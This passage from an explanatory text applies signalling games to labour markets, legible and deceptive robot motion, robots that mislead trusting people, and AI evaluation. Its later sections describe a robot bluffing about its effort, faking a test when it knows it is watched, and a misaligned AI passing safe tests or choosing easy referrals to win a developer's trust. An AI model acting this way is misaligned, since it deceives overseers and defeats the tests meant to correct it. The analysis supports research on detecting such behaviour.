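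Cui and colleagues found no such losses in the months after the tool arrived. Rates of interviewing, hiring and job completion stayed steady, as did bids and wages. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the simulation removes the signal completely, whereas employers in 2023 still gave it some weight. Totals can also stay stable while the mix of people hired changes. But the 19 per cent figure is a prediction that nobody has observed.

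The clearest losers in the real data are people who kept writing their own tailored letters and got less credit for them. Newcomers may have lost too, because employers turned to work histories that newcomers do not have. First-time jobseekers and college applicants could fare even worse, since they often have no record to offer.

### When to drop a signalling explanation

Any of these observations should lead an analyst to abandon a signalling explanation, or to apply it to only part of a reward:

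- Equally able people do equally well with and without the signal, in a study precise enough to detect the expected difference. A vague estimate near zero is not enough.
- Observers never see the signal, or they already see the quality it is supposed to reveal. If employers had known everyone's GED scores, the certificate could have told them nothing more about skill.
- The worse types would also gain by sending the signal, after paying for it, yet they do not send it. Something else must be stopping them, such as a rule or a lack of access.
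- The signal becomes cheap for everyone, observers know this, and they reward it as much as before. They probably value the action for its own sake.
- People's output rises after they take the action by as much as their pay does.
- A new minimum forces the lowest types to send more of the signal, and the types just above them do not respond.
- Equally productive people with different credentials still earn different amounts long after employers have seen their work. A pay scale or licensing rule may be tying the reward to the credential.

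## Planning robot actions that make the robot's goal clear

When a robot and a person clear a table together, neither gains from a misunderstanding, so the person, unlike an employer or a car buyer, doesn't have to ask what the robot would gain by being misread. If the person can tell early which of two cups the robot is reaching for, they can pick up the other one, and both finish sooner. But when the cups stand close together, the most efficient reaches for them look much alike.

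In signalling game terms, the robot is the sender, its goal is the type, the path of its hand is the signal, and the person's choice of cup is the response. To plan a path that the person will understand, the robot needs a model of how people infer goals from movement.

### Inverse planning

In *inverse planning*, an observer works backwards from an actor's actions to the goal they were planned to achieve. The observer assumes that the actor is behaving efficiently and asks which goal the actions would serve best. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes this as Bayesian inference, in which the observer estimates the probability of an action under each goal by imagining how someone with that goal would plan. *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020) credits Baker and colleagues with the framework. Psychologists call the assumption of efficiency the *principle of rational action*, and experiments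 suggest that people apply it to robots too.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turn the idea into a formula. They assume that the observer has some notion of what a path costs the robot, such as its length, and considers a path exponentially less likely the more it costs. The probability that a robot heading for goal G would start with the movement seen so far is the total weight of all paths to G that start that way, divided by the total weight of all paths to G. Adding up every possible path is impractical, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each total using its cheapest path. This leaves one number for each goal, its excess cost:

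x_G = C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S).

Here S is where the hand started, Q is where it is now, C(S→Q) is the cost of the movement so far, and V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given point. The excess cost is therefore the amount by which the robot's opening movement has lengthened the trip to G. The posterior is

P(G | S→Q) = P(G) e^(−x_G) ÷ Σ P(G′) e^(−x_G′),

where the sum runs over all the possible goals.

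Suppose the robot is reaching for the right-hand one of two cups. Both are 10 units from its hand. The observer initially considers them equally likely targets, and a path's cost is its length. After 4 units of a direct reach, the hand is 6 units from the right-hand cup and 6.3 from the left-hand one. The excess costs are 4 + 6 − 10 = 0 and 4 + 6.3 − 10 = 0.3, so the posterior for the right-hand cup is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 0.57. The hand is 40% of the way to the cup, and the observer can still do little better than guess.

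Now suppose the hand first veers right. After 4.4 units it is 5.8 from the right-hand cup and 6.6 from the other, so the excess path lengths are 0.2 and 1.0. The posterior for the right-hand cup is e^(−0.2) ÷ (e^(−0.2) + e^(−1.0)), or about 0.69. If the hand then goes straight to that cup, the whole path is 10.2 units long, only 2 per cent longer than the direct one.

These figures depend on how strictly the observer expects the robot to be efficient. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) represents this with a factor β that multiplies the costs. Setting β to 2 in the cup example raises the two posteriors to 0.65 and 0.83. A robot that overestimates β will expect people to understand it sooner than they do.

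*Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations with Plan Predictability Bias* (2018) argues that people can't consider every possible plan in a complicated situation, so they compare a few that they find easy to predict.

### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that moving as people expect can conflict with making intentions clear, although roboticists had often assumed that the first ensured the second. *Predictable motion* is what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect, while *legible motion* lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Similarly, careful handwriting is easy to read, but a friend who opened someone's diary would not expect to find it there, because people write less carefully in a diary than in a letter.

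The direct reach is the more predictable of the two paths in the cup example. Dragan and Srinivasa score predictability as e^(−C), so the detour scores e^(−0.2), or 82 per cent, of what the direct path does. But the detour is more legible. Their legibility score is a weighted average of the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal G* during the movement:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt.

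Here ξ(t) is the hand's position at time t, and f(t) is a weight that is larger at earlier times, such as T − t for a movement that ends at time T. We can approximate the score for the two cup paths from the posterior at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through the movement, weighted 3 : 2 : 1.

| | One quarter | One half | Three quarters | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
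| Detour | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The direct path's score, for example, is (3 × 0.54 + 2 × 0.61 + 0.76) ÷ 6 = 0.60.

Dragan and Srinivasa find a legible path by starting with the most predictable one and altering it in small steps that raise its legibility score. The path gradually bends away from the wrong object. Animators use this kind of exaggeration to make a character's intentions clear, but here it resulted from raising the score, without anyone programming it into the planner.

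The path has to bend more when the objects are closer together. With three objects in a row, the direct path to the middle one is the most legible, because bending either way would suggest one of its neighbours. The planner may steer the robot closer to an obstacle than people expect if that helps distinguish the goals.

### What observers made of the paths

In an online experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa, 432 people watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two nearby objects. To measure legibility, the researchers asked people to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. Legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, compared with about 2.5 for random guessing. The difference between legible and predictable paths was statistically significant, but it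 explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

Other participants knew the goal, imagined how the character would reach for it, and then rated how well the video matched what they had imagined. Overall, the predictable path scored 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. The difference was clear for the dot and absent for HERB. The paper also reports a significant difference for the human, but the p-value it gives, 0.28, is not significant.

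The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move and got five different answers. One person thought its large hand would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object, while another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The formula depends on what the observer considers efficient, and each observer may have a different idea of that for an unfamiliar machine.

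### When exaggeration goes too far

With two goals and the cost function that Dragan and Srinivasa use, the legibility score keeps rising as the path bends further. The formula compares the listed goals only with each other, so a path that makes no sense for either goal can still make one more probable than the other. If the hand in the cup example swung so far out that the excess cost was 4 for the right-hand cup and 7 for the other, the posterior for the right-hand cup would be 0.95.

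A real observer might decide that the robot was broken or doing something else. Suppose the observer gives that possibility a fixed weight of 0.05, alongside the weights e^(−x_G) for the two cups. The posterior for the right-hand cup is then 0.56 for the direct path and 0.66 for the modest detour, but only 0.26 for the wild swing. After the wild swing, the observer would put the chance that the robot wanted neither cup at 0.72.

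In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa propose limiting the planner to a *trust region* of paths whose cost stays below a ceiling. Within this region, the observer still finds the motion reasonable enough for the formula to apply. They tested a direct path and six increasingly exaggerated ones, with cost ceilings that doubled from 10 to 320. The 297 participants again stopped a video when they knew the goal. Legibility rose until the ceiling reached 40 and then levelled off.

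The researchers had expected it to fall at the highest ceilings, but it did not fall significantly. With the most exaggerated path, people tended either to answer almost at once or to wait until the end, so the test revealed little about the middle of the movement. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of a path. They were more confident in their answers with a ceiling of 40 than with the direct path or a ceiling of 320. They were also much more inclined to think that the most exaggerated path led to neither goal. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.45 for the difference in confidence between the ceilings of 40 and 320, which does not fit its test statistic and is probably a misprint.)

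The value of 40 applies to one scene and one cost function, so designers can't simply copy it to another robot. And a trust region only keeps the planner away from paths where the model of the observer fails, without correcting that model.

### Sharing a task with the robot

Guessing a robot's goal early is useful only if it helps people do something. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), had 18 people fill tea orders with a robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup while the person worked out which one it was reaching for and collected the matching ingredients. Each person worked with predictable motion, legible motion and *functional* motion, which only has to reach the goal without hitting anything.

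People identified the right cup 33 per cent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion when the cups were close together, but there was no difference when they were far apart. Even with the cups close together, total task time was not significantly shorter, partly because some people who had guessed correctly stopped to look back at the robot to check. Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion.

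Functional motion did worst, but the researchers had deliberately picked the least legible path from a small set. Some participants attributed motives to its random twists, and one commented that the robot had "tricked me".

Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as the more predictable. Some described it as direct or efficient, and one wrongly thought the predictable motion had headed for the wrong cup at first. But in an online follow-up, 16 people who did not need to infer the goal chose the predictable motion as closer to what they expected about 70 per cent of the time. The original participants seem to have concluded that they had expected the motion they found easy to work with. Users' ratings of a robot's predictability may therefore measure how easy it is to work with.

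### Exaggerating only when it helps

Many newer planners learn from demonstrations using a *diffusion model*, which generates a path by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, trained one with an adjustable setting that runs from −1 for ambiguous motion, through 0 for predictable motion, to 1 for legible motion. Set to 1, it matched an earlier system, Legibility Diffuser, in simulated reaching tasks. They score each position by how near it is to the possible goals, without considering whether the route there was efficient, so their method assumes a simpler observer than inverse planning does.

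In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) let the robot decide when to exaggerate its movements. The system draws an ellipse around the route to the target. If another object lies inside the ellipse, the robot uses a style learned from the most legible fifth of the demonstrations. Otherwise, it uses a style learned from the most efficient fifth. The table gives results for a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks. On its scales, 0 and 1 are roughly the lowest and highest values in the training data. "Separation" measures how far the arm stays from the wrong block, especially early on.

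| | Ambiguous scene: separation | Ambiguous scene: efficiency | Clear scene: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Style chosen to suit the scene | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

The adaptive system also ran on a real arm. But neither group tested its motion on human observers. A measure that always rewards distance from the wrong block has the same flaw as legibility without a trust region, so Legibility Diffuser's score of 0.89 could come from very clear motion or from motion that people would find baffling. The adaptive system is unlikely to exaggerate more than the demonstrations it learned from, which provides a rough safeguard.

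A robot can also exaggerate a whole plan, such as the order in which it carries out a series of tasks. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, generated up to 200 plans for each problem and picked the one that best revealed the robot's goal to a simulated observer. In a standard delivery problem, legibility tripled, but the plans were 3.2 times as long as the shortest ones. With a small penalty for length, legibility rose by 43 per cent and length by 17 per cent. In a block-stacking problem without a penalty, plans averaged more than six times the shortest length, because the robot could keep repeating actions that hinted at its goal.

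### Showing users what the robot has understood

In *shared control*, a person steers a robot arm, often because a disability limits their movement, while the robot guesses their goal and helps. The person is the first sender, and the robot infers the goal from how they move the joystick. But the person cannot see what the robot has inferred. If the robot takes an efficient path towards one of two neighbouring objects, the person has to keep steering in case it has chosen the wrong one.

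*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose assistance reveals its guess about the user's goal. At each moment, the robot scores a possible movement by comparing how likely a user heading for the inferred goal would be to make it with how likely a user heading for the most easily confused alternative would be. It multiplies this score by an adjustable weight and adds the result to a measure of progress towards the goal.

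Twenty people tried the system in a simulation that paused halfway through each attempt. With ordinary assistance, they could tell 54 per cent of the time which of two goals the robot had inferred, hardly better than chance. A medium weight on legibility raised this to 96 per cent, and a high weight to 99 per cent. The high weight made the robot seem more intuitive but did not improve ratings of collaboration, and some people found it too assertive.

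In a second study, 15 people used a real robot arm. Legible assistance reduced their steering effort by 27 per cent but increased the average time per task from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. That may be a good trade-off for a user who tires easily. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Clear motion could expose the mistake sooner, but their robot also takes more control as its confidence grows, so the user might struggle to correct it.

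### Observers who see and want different things

Whether a path is legible depends on the observer. Persiani and Hellström describe a rescue robot whose commander follows it on a map that does not show the rubble. A sensible route around the rubble might look to the commander like a trip to another room. The robot therefore has to use the commander's map to work out what its actions would mean to the commander, and its own map to work out how much effort they would take. This requires a *second-order theory of mind*, a model of what the observer believes about the robot.

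Observers may also see only part of a robot's path. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) calculated paths for an observer who could see only one area. A path designed for a full view bypassed that area and scored 0.33 for legibility, compared with 0.44 for a straight line and 0.45 for a path designed for the restricted view.

Yammanuru and colleagues also give each observer a number from −1 to 1 for how much the robot wants that observer to know its goal. In one example, a friendly and an unfriendly observer watched overlapping areas. The planner found a path that raised legibility for the friendly observer from 0.44 to 0.54 and stayed out of the unfriendly observer's sight. When one observer's area lies entirely inside the other's, hiding the goal from one can make it less clear to the other. These examples were computed with fixed observers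 whose views and motives the robot already knew.

### Comparison with a signalling game

The detour in the cup example takes the robot an extra 0.2 units of effort. Suppose the person has to commit to a cup at that point and judges the robot's goal correctly with a probability equal to the posterior. The detour raises that probability by about 0.12, so it is worthwhile if a correct judgement is worth more than about 1.7 units to the pair.

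A robot that wanted the left-hand cup could make the same movement, at a cost of 1.0 instead of 0.2. This difference resembles the one between Spence's two groups, but here the signal is honest because the robot and the person have a common interest, as with the sexton's lanterns. Even if the detour had no cost, the robot would gain nothing by misleading the person into reaching for the cup the robot wanted.

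If interests agree, words should work too, and they may work better. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. Their accuracy was about:

- 14 per cent with no signal, no better than picking one of the six answers at random
- 44 per cent with body movements such as leaning or crouching
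- 58 per cent with lights
- 82 per cent with speech
- 88 per cent with written text

Body movements also slightly lowered people's confidence, from 4.7 to 4.2 out of 7, although their answers were more often right. The comparison probably favoured text, since the videos enlarged the display and the researchers had not optimised the movements for legibility. Text is also of little use to someone who cannot read the language or is standing behind the robot.

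Motion does not need a shared code, unlike words or lanterns. Moving right suggests that the robot's goal is the right-hand cup to anyone who expects it to be efficient. Observers can infer the goal because the movement has a lower cost for one cup than for the other. In Spence's market, the difference in cost also has to deter imitators.

The receiver in a signalling game also differs from the observer in the legibility formula because, in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the receiver's beliefs take account of how the sender actually behaves. If the robot always bears right for the right-hand cup and left for the other, a receiver who knew this would be certain of the goal as soon as the hand turned, and a much smaller detour would be enough. The observer in the formula reaches a probability of only 0.69 because it treats the detour as a slightly inefficient attempt to reach a cup. It is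 a *trusting observer*, one who assumes that the actor simply pursues its objective and is not trying to influence beliefs. When the robot and the person want the same thing, this trust means a little extra effort for both, but a robot that gained from being misunderstood could exploit it.

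## Predicting when a robot will mislead its observer

Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch two plates, and it comes back with one. The person concludes that carrying plates is hard for the robot and fetches the other. The robot could have carried both, but brought one so that the person would do the rest. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, use this example to work out when a robot does better by misleading people.

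In the game, the robot knows both its own objective and the person's, while the person knows only their own. The robot is the sender, its objective is the type, and the number of plates is the signal. The robot chooses the actions that maximize its reward, given a model of how the person will respond, and nobody programs it to deceive.

### Four models of the person

Losey and Sadigh compare robots that make four different assumptions about the person.

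- **Informed:** The person already knows the robot's objective, so the robot does not try to exploit any uncertainty. Losey and Sadigh call this robot conservative.
- **Teachable:** The robot can make the person believe that it has any objective it likes. They call this robot optimistic.
- **Rational:** The person updates by Bayes' rule and knows that the robot may be acting to influence them.
- **Trusting:** The person learns from the robot's actions but assumes that it behaves as it would towards an informed person.

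A rational person and a trusting person can start with the same prior and see the same action, yet reach different conclusions, because they disagree about how often each type of robot would act that way.

### Carrying plates

The robot and the person have two chances to fetch plates. Each can carry up to two plates per trip, but a prohibitive penalty stops them from carrying at the same time. At the end, each gets 1 point for every plate on the table, whoever brought it. The carrier loses θu² points for carrying u plates on a trip, where the effort weight θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person.

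If the robot carries two plates on both trips, the payoffs are:

- Robot: 4 − 0.2 × (2² + 2²) = 2.4
- Person: 4

If the robot brings one plate and then stops, and the person brings two on the second trip, they are:

- Robot: 3 − 0.2 × 1² = 2.8
- Person: 3 − 0.25 × 2² = 2

The robot gains 0.4 by misleading the person, who loses 2, and the table ends up a plate short.

Bringing one plate is persuasive because some robots would bring only one even if they weren't trying to influence anyone. On a single trip, two plates are worth 2 − 4θ to a robot with effort weight θ, and one plate is worth 1 − θ. Two plates are better than one if θ is below ⅓, and one is better than none if θ is below 1. A trusting person who sees one plate therefore concludes that the robot's θ is between ⅓ and 1, when it is actually 0.2.

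Losey and Sadigh's results for the different models are:

| Robot's model of the person | Robot's plates | Person's plates | Robot's payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 2, then 2 | None | 2.4 | 4 |
| Teachable | None | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Rational, uniform prior | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational, prior favouring low effort weights | 2, then 2 | None | 2.4 | 4 |
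| Trusting, either prior | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

### Why a rational person resists only sometimes

The robot gets 3 − θ if bringing one plate persuades the person to make the second trip, and 4 − 8θ if it carries everything itself. Bringing one plate is therefore better for any robot with an effort weight θ above 1/7. Robots with weights between 1/7 and ⅓ are bluffing, and those with weights between ⅓ and 1 are not. A rational person allows for the bluffing, but a trusting person does not know that any robots bluff.

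Under the uniform prior, every effort weight from 0 to 1.5 is equally likely. Bluffers then make up only 2/9 of the robots that would bring one plate. After seeing one plate, a rational person's average estimate of the effort weight is 4/7, and a trusting person's is 2/3. Both estimates are above 1/3, so both people make the second trip. The rational person knows that some robots bluff but can't tell that this one does.

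The other prior is a Boltzmann distribution, in which probability falls exponentially as the effort weight rises. Under this prior, about 85 per cent of the robots that would bring one plate are bluffers. Losey and Sadigh put the rational person's average estimate at 0.22, so this person leaves the second trip to the robot. A robot that had brought one plate would then have to fetch two more, for a payoff of 3 − 0.2 × (1² + 2²) = 2. It would do better to carry two plates on each trip, for a payoff of 2.4. The trusting person, who ignores the bluffers, estimates 0.43 and fetches the plates.

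The example also depends on who expects to make the second trip. The person gains 2 − 1 = 1 by fetching two plates, and would gain the same if the robot fetched one more. So the person would have no strict reason to help, even if they believed the robot. Losey and Sadigh settle the question by assuming that both parties coordinate on the same equilibrium, which they acknowledge is not true in general.

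### Pushing a table

Misleading actions can also leave both parties better off, at least in simulation. Losey and Sadigh simulated a robot and a person pushing a table towards a goal. Each wanted the table to finish close to the goal but didn't want to push hard. The person initially estimated the robot's effort weight at around 0.1, although it was about 5 on average, and adjusted this estimate whenever the robot pushed differently than expected.

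A robot that treated the person as trusting began by pulling the table away from the goal. The person inferred that the robot gave the goal little weight and took over. The robot used more effort in total than the conservative and optimistic robots did, but its overall cost was lower because the table finished closer to the goal. The person's cost was lower too. This held at every learning rate tested, and robots put less effort into pulling when the person learned faster.

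The person probably benefited because their first estimate was badly wrong. They expected a nearly tireless helper, but pushing took this robot a lot of effort. Pulling the table away falsely suggested that the robot did not want to reach the goal, but it also correctly showed the person that they would have to do most of the work. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that false beliefs are good for people. In the plate game, where the robot was willing to carry everything, the misled person lost half their payoff.

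### When the robot misjudges the person

Pulling the table away wastes effort if the person doesn't learn from it. Losey and Sadigh also simulated people who never changed their estimate and people who assumed the robot would keep doing what it was doing. With these people, the robot that expected a trusting learner could do worse than both the conservative and the optimistic robots. It lost less if it expected people to learn quickly, because it made fewer misleading moves. Losey and Sadigh recommend that a robot start by assuming the person learns quickly when it is unsure about them.

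The plate game shows how confident a robot needs to be. Bringing one plate gives it 2.8 if the person takes over and 2 if it has to make the second trip itself. If the person takes over with probability p, bluffing beats carrying everything when

2.8p + 2(1 − p) > 2.4,

which means p must be above one half.

### Ten people and a pendulum

To try the idea on real people, Losey and Sadigh asked ten volunteers, aged 18 to 29, to balance a simulated pendulum with a virtual robot. One version of the robot always helped. The other pushed the pendulum off balance at the start, to make the person take over. Each volunteer had five attempts with each version and then answered a survey. The average scores, out of 7, were:

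| | Helpful robot | Unbalancing robot |
|---|---|---|
| I could tell what the robot wanted | 5.45 | 5.05 |
| The robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright | 5.60 | 3.45 |
| I adapted to the robot | 3.75 | 5.10 |

The first difference was not statistically significant, but the other two were. With the unbalancing robot, people also controlled the pendulum for more of the time, and it stayed upright for less of the time. They thought they understood both robots about equally well, but they doubted that the unbalancing robot's goal was to get the pendulum upright, even though it was.

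Because every volunteer tried both versions, ten people are enough to show that the trick can work on this task, but not how often it would work on other people or whether it would keep working. The extra effort may have had little to do with beliefs, since a falling pendulum needs attention whatever the robot's objective is. The second row combines two questions, one of which was whether the robot's objective differed from the volunteer's. It did differ, because the robot was also meant to get people more involved, so some of the low scores may have been accurate.

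Losey and Sadigh suggest using such robots in rehabilitation, where patients may make less effort if a machine helps too much. A patient might agree in advance to be misled. Judging by the volunteers' answers, people who have not been told may simply misunderstand the robot.

### Motion designed to deceive

In Losey and Sadigh's games, misleading behaviour emerges because it increases the robot's reward. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, made deception the aim. Their planner reverses the legibility calculation and searches for a path that makes the true goal seem unlikely. In the earlier cup example, a robot that wanted the left-hand cup could start by veering right. A trusting observer would then give its true goal a probability of only 0.31, and the detour would add 1 unit to a 10-unit path.

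When the researchers asked six novices to draw deceptive paths for a simple on-screen robot, most drew paths that headed for the wrong object first. The planner produced similar feints for a real robot arm, and these fooled significantly more people than direct reaches did. Some of those who were fooled explained that the movement would have been inefficient if the robot had been reaching for the other bottle, so they were misled by the same assumption of efficiency that makes legible motion work.

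Twelve people then played a game in which they tried to grab the bottle that the robot was reaching for. After two honest practice rounds, the robot made a feint. Seven players thought it had meant to deceive them, three attributed the movement to how the arm worked, and two thought a programmer had designed it by hand. On average, players rated the robot as a better opponent afterwards but trusted it less. The sample is small, but it suggests that people might stay credulous partly because they can mistake a deliberate feint for a mechanical quirk.

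Even harmless tricks can reduce trust. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) studied 90 people taking a toy cone from a robot arm. The arm either handed it over directly or first whisked it out of reach several times, as Turkish ice cream sellers do. People enjoyed the tricks more than the plain handover, but they rated the robot as less reliable, less transparent and less safe. Those who eventually got the cone felt no safer than those who did not.

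### What people learn from repeated encounters

A feint becomes less effective with repetition. In a six-round online experiment with 51 people, Dragan and colleagues found that a robot that always feinted towards the wrong goal fooled everyone in the first round but far fewer people by the last. Mixing feints with honest movements fooled people more often overall. As in Matching Pennies, an opponent who knows a signal is always false can assume the opposite, so in theory the robot's best long-run strategy is to feint at random half the time.

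Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, report that people learned within 12 encounters to disregard a robot's attempts to influence them. The researchers then tried to prevent this with a drone whose path repeatedly crossed those of people fetching blocks. The drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way late to keep people unsure of its objective.

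Over 25 encounters with each of 11 people, the unpredictable drone had to back away less on average than the predictable one. The predictable drone backed away somewhat more in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that people had learned to exploit it.

Unpredictability can reduce trust, however. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, had 30 people drive in a simulator while a robot car tried to merge into their lane, 20 times with each of three control systems. When the car yielded predictably, drivers increasingly refused to let it in. When it was hard to predict, they gave way more often, but their median trust rating fell from 5 to 2 out of 7. A third system, which switched between the two approaches, got drivers to yield about as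 often as the unpredictable one and had a median trust rating of 3.

In a separate simulation, Mun and colleagues found that a car that was openly assertive had no more influence than one that openly yielded, and concluded that predictability was what mattered. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when unsure about the car and aggressive when sure, so this result was almost inevitable.

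Robots can also try to uncover what people are hiding. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that steer people into situations where their actions reveal their goals. The person is then the sender, and the robot is a receiver that can influence which signals it sees.

### Announcing the policy in advance

A robot can influence people without hiding its strategy. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong, 2025) applies Bayesian persuasion to a robot car that meets a human driver at a junction. The car commits publicly to a rule for when it will nudge forward as a warning.

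Suppose, with invented numbers, that the driver thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the car will go. Pulling out without checking gains the driver 1 if the car stops and loses 4 if it goes. Waiting to check loses 1 if the car stops and nothing if it goes. The driver will wait if the chance that the car will go is at least ⅓. If the car always nudges before going and also nudges half the time when it is going to stop, a nudge raises the driver's estimate to

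0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = ⅓,

which is just enough to make the driver wait.

Peng and colleagues add a trust level between 0 and 1, which measures how far the driver moves from the prior towards the Bayesian posterior. The lower the trust level, the less often the car can mislead the driver. At a trust level of 1/2, the driver waits only if the posterior is at least 7/15, so nudging works only if the car does it in at most 2/7 of the cases where it is going to stop. Below 1/6, no nudge works, even if the car nudges only when it is going to go.

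The researchers tested their method only in simulation and assumed that the car knows how much each driver trusts it. Something must also hold the car to its announced rule, as with the prosecutor.

### Hiding information from a partner

A robot may have reason to hide what it can do, even from a person who shares its goals. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, consider a team that has five steps to reach either a near block worth 1 or a far one worth 2. A capable robot can help with either, but a limited one can only move towards the near block. The person thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the robot is capable. From some starting points, the best plan is for both types to head for the near block, so the person learns nothing about which type the robot is.

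A person who instantly understood the robot's first move could start towards the far block, watch the robot, and turn back if it proved to be limited. That would be worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average, compared with 1 for the near block. But the person in the example changes their mind only gradually, so revealing the robot's type takes more time than the team has. In simulations, hiding the type was the best plan more often when tasks were short or people learned slowly.

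In two experiments with 43 people in total, teams scored higher with robots that hid their type than with robots that got a bonus for revealing it. The in-person task favored hiding because teams scored when the person and the robot picked matching blocks, and a robot that behaves the same way whatever its type is easier to match.

An assistant that shares a person's goals can have other reasons to withhold information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that suppressing an observation can let the assistant communicate what it knows, discover what the person prefers, or simplify a choice that the person might otherwise get wrong. The second reason disappears if the person can state their preferences.

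### Conditions that predict concealment

To predict whether a robot will mislead someone for its own benefit, an analyst can check three things.

1. **Opposed interests.** The robot must gain from the false belief at the person's expense. In the plate game it gains 0.4 and the person loses 2. If the robot counted each point the person lost as a loss of w points to itself, it would bluff only if 0.4 were more than 2w. A weight of 0.2 on the person's payoff is enough to remove the temptation.
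2. **A credulous observer.** People are easier to mislead if they have little experience of the robot, rarely find out what it was really doing, or assume that odd movements have innocent causes.
3. **A favourable prior.** An honest robot must be reasonably likely to act in the same way. If everyone knew that all robots had effort weights below ⅓, a single plate would have no honest explanation, and even a trusting person might become suspicious.

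The last two conditions can partly replace each other. The robot misled even a rational person under the uniform prior, because bluffers were rare, but it could mislead only a trusting person under the Boltzmann prior, where bluffers were common.

The owner of the plate-carrying robot could test it by watching how many plates it brings when nobody is available to help. A robot with an effort weight of 0.2 would normally bring two plates on each trip, which would expose the bluff. If it knew about the test, it could bring one plate on each of the two trips, for a payoff of 1.6 rather than 2.4. Faking the result would therefore lower its payoff by 0.8, but it would come out ahead if it expected to bluff more than twice later and gain 0.4 each time.

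## Judging an AI that may be imitating a trustworthy one

An AI system that will write a company's software or advise its customers may have much more to gain from giving a false impression than the plate-carrying robot did. Its type is *aligned* if it wants what its developer wants, and *misaligned* if its objective conflicts with the developer's. The AI is the sender, and its behaviour in a test is the signal. The developer is the receiver and responds by deploying the AI or holding it back. Both types want the developer's trust because neither can achieve anything without it.

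Suppose the developer puts the chance that the AI is aligned at 90 per cent. Deploying an aligned AI is worth 10 to the developer and deploying a misaligned one costs 50, so deployment is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The developer first runs a test in which nothing real is at stake. A misaligned AI that knows this gives up nothing by behaving well, so both types pass. The posterior is

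(1 × 0.9) ÷ (1 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) = 0.9.

This is a pooling equilibrium, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would leave the posterior at 90 per cent. If a misaligned AI would do 200 of damage instead of 50, the expected value of deployment would be −11, and no number of passes on such tests could justify it. A test that half of misaligned AIs failed would be more useful, since a pass would raise the posterior to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95 per cent.

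A test completely separates trustworthy AIs from misaligned ones only if a misaligned AI would lose more by passing it than it would gain from the developer's trust. Developers can look for behaviour that would make a misaligned AI lose that much, or they can keep the AI unsure whether it is being tested.

### Asking for human input

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest that an AI's willingness to seek human input might signal alignment. An AI that shares the human's goals loses little when the human overrides its choice, while an AI with other goals loses more. Deference would then work as a signal in the same way as education in Spence's model.

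Suppose an AI makes 20 decisions and must refer 10 of them to a human to earn the developer's trust. That trust is worth 15 to the AI, whether it is aligned or misaligned, and each referral loses either type 0.2 through delay. A misaligned AI wants something different from the human on half of the 20 decisions, and it loses another 4 each time the human makes one of those. If the developer picks the 10 decisions at random, an aligned AI loses 2 and a misaligned one loses 2 + 5 × 4 = 22 on average, so only the aligned AI gains more from being trusted than it loses.

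Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield object to their own idea on the grounds that an AI could exploit a rule that merely counted requests. It could ask about decisions where it agrees with the human and act alone on the others. In the example, a misaligned AI that chose its own 10 referrals would lose only 2, the same as an aligned one. They suggest that a better design would also take into account what the AI asks about, but they do not develop one. One candidate is to select the referrals at random, but this works only if the human can tell good choices from bad. If the human approves whatever the AI recommends, the only disadvantage of referrals for a misaligned AI is the delay.

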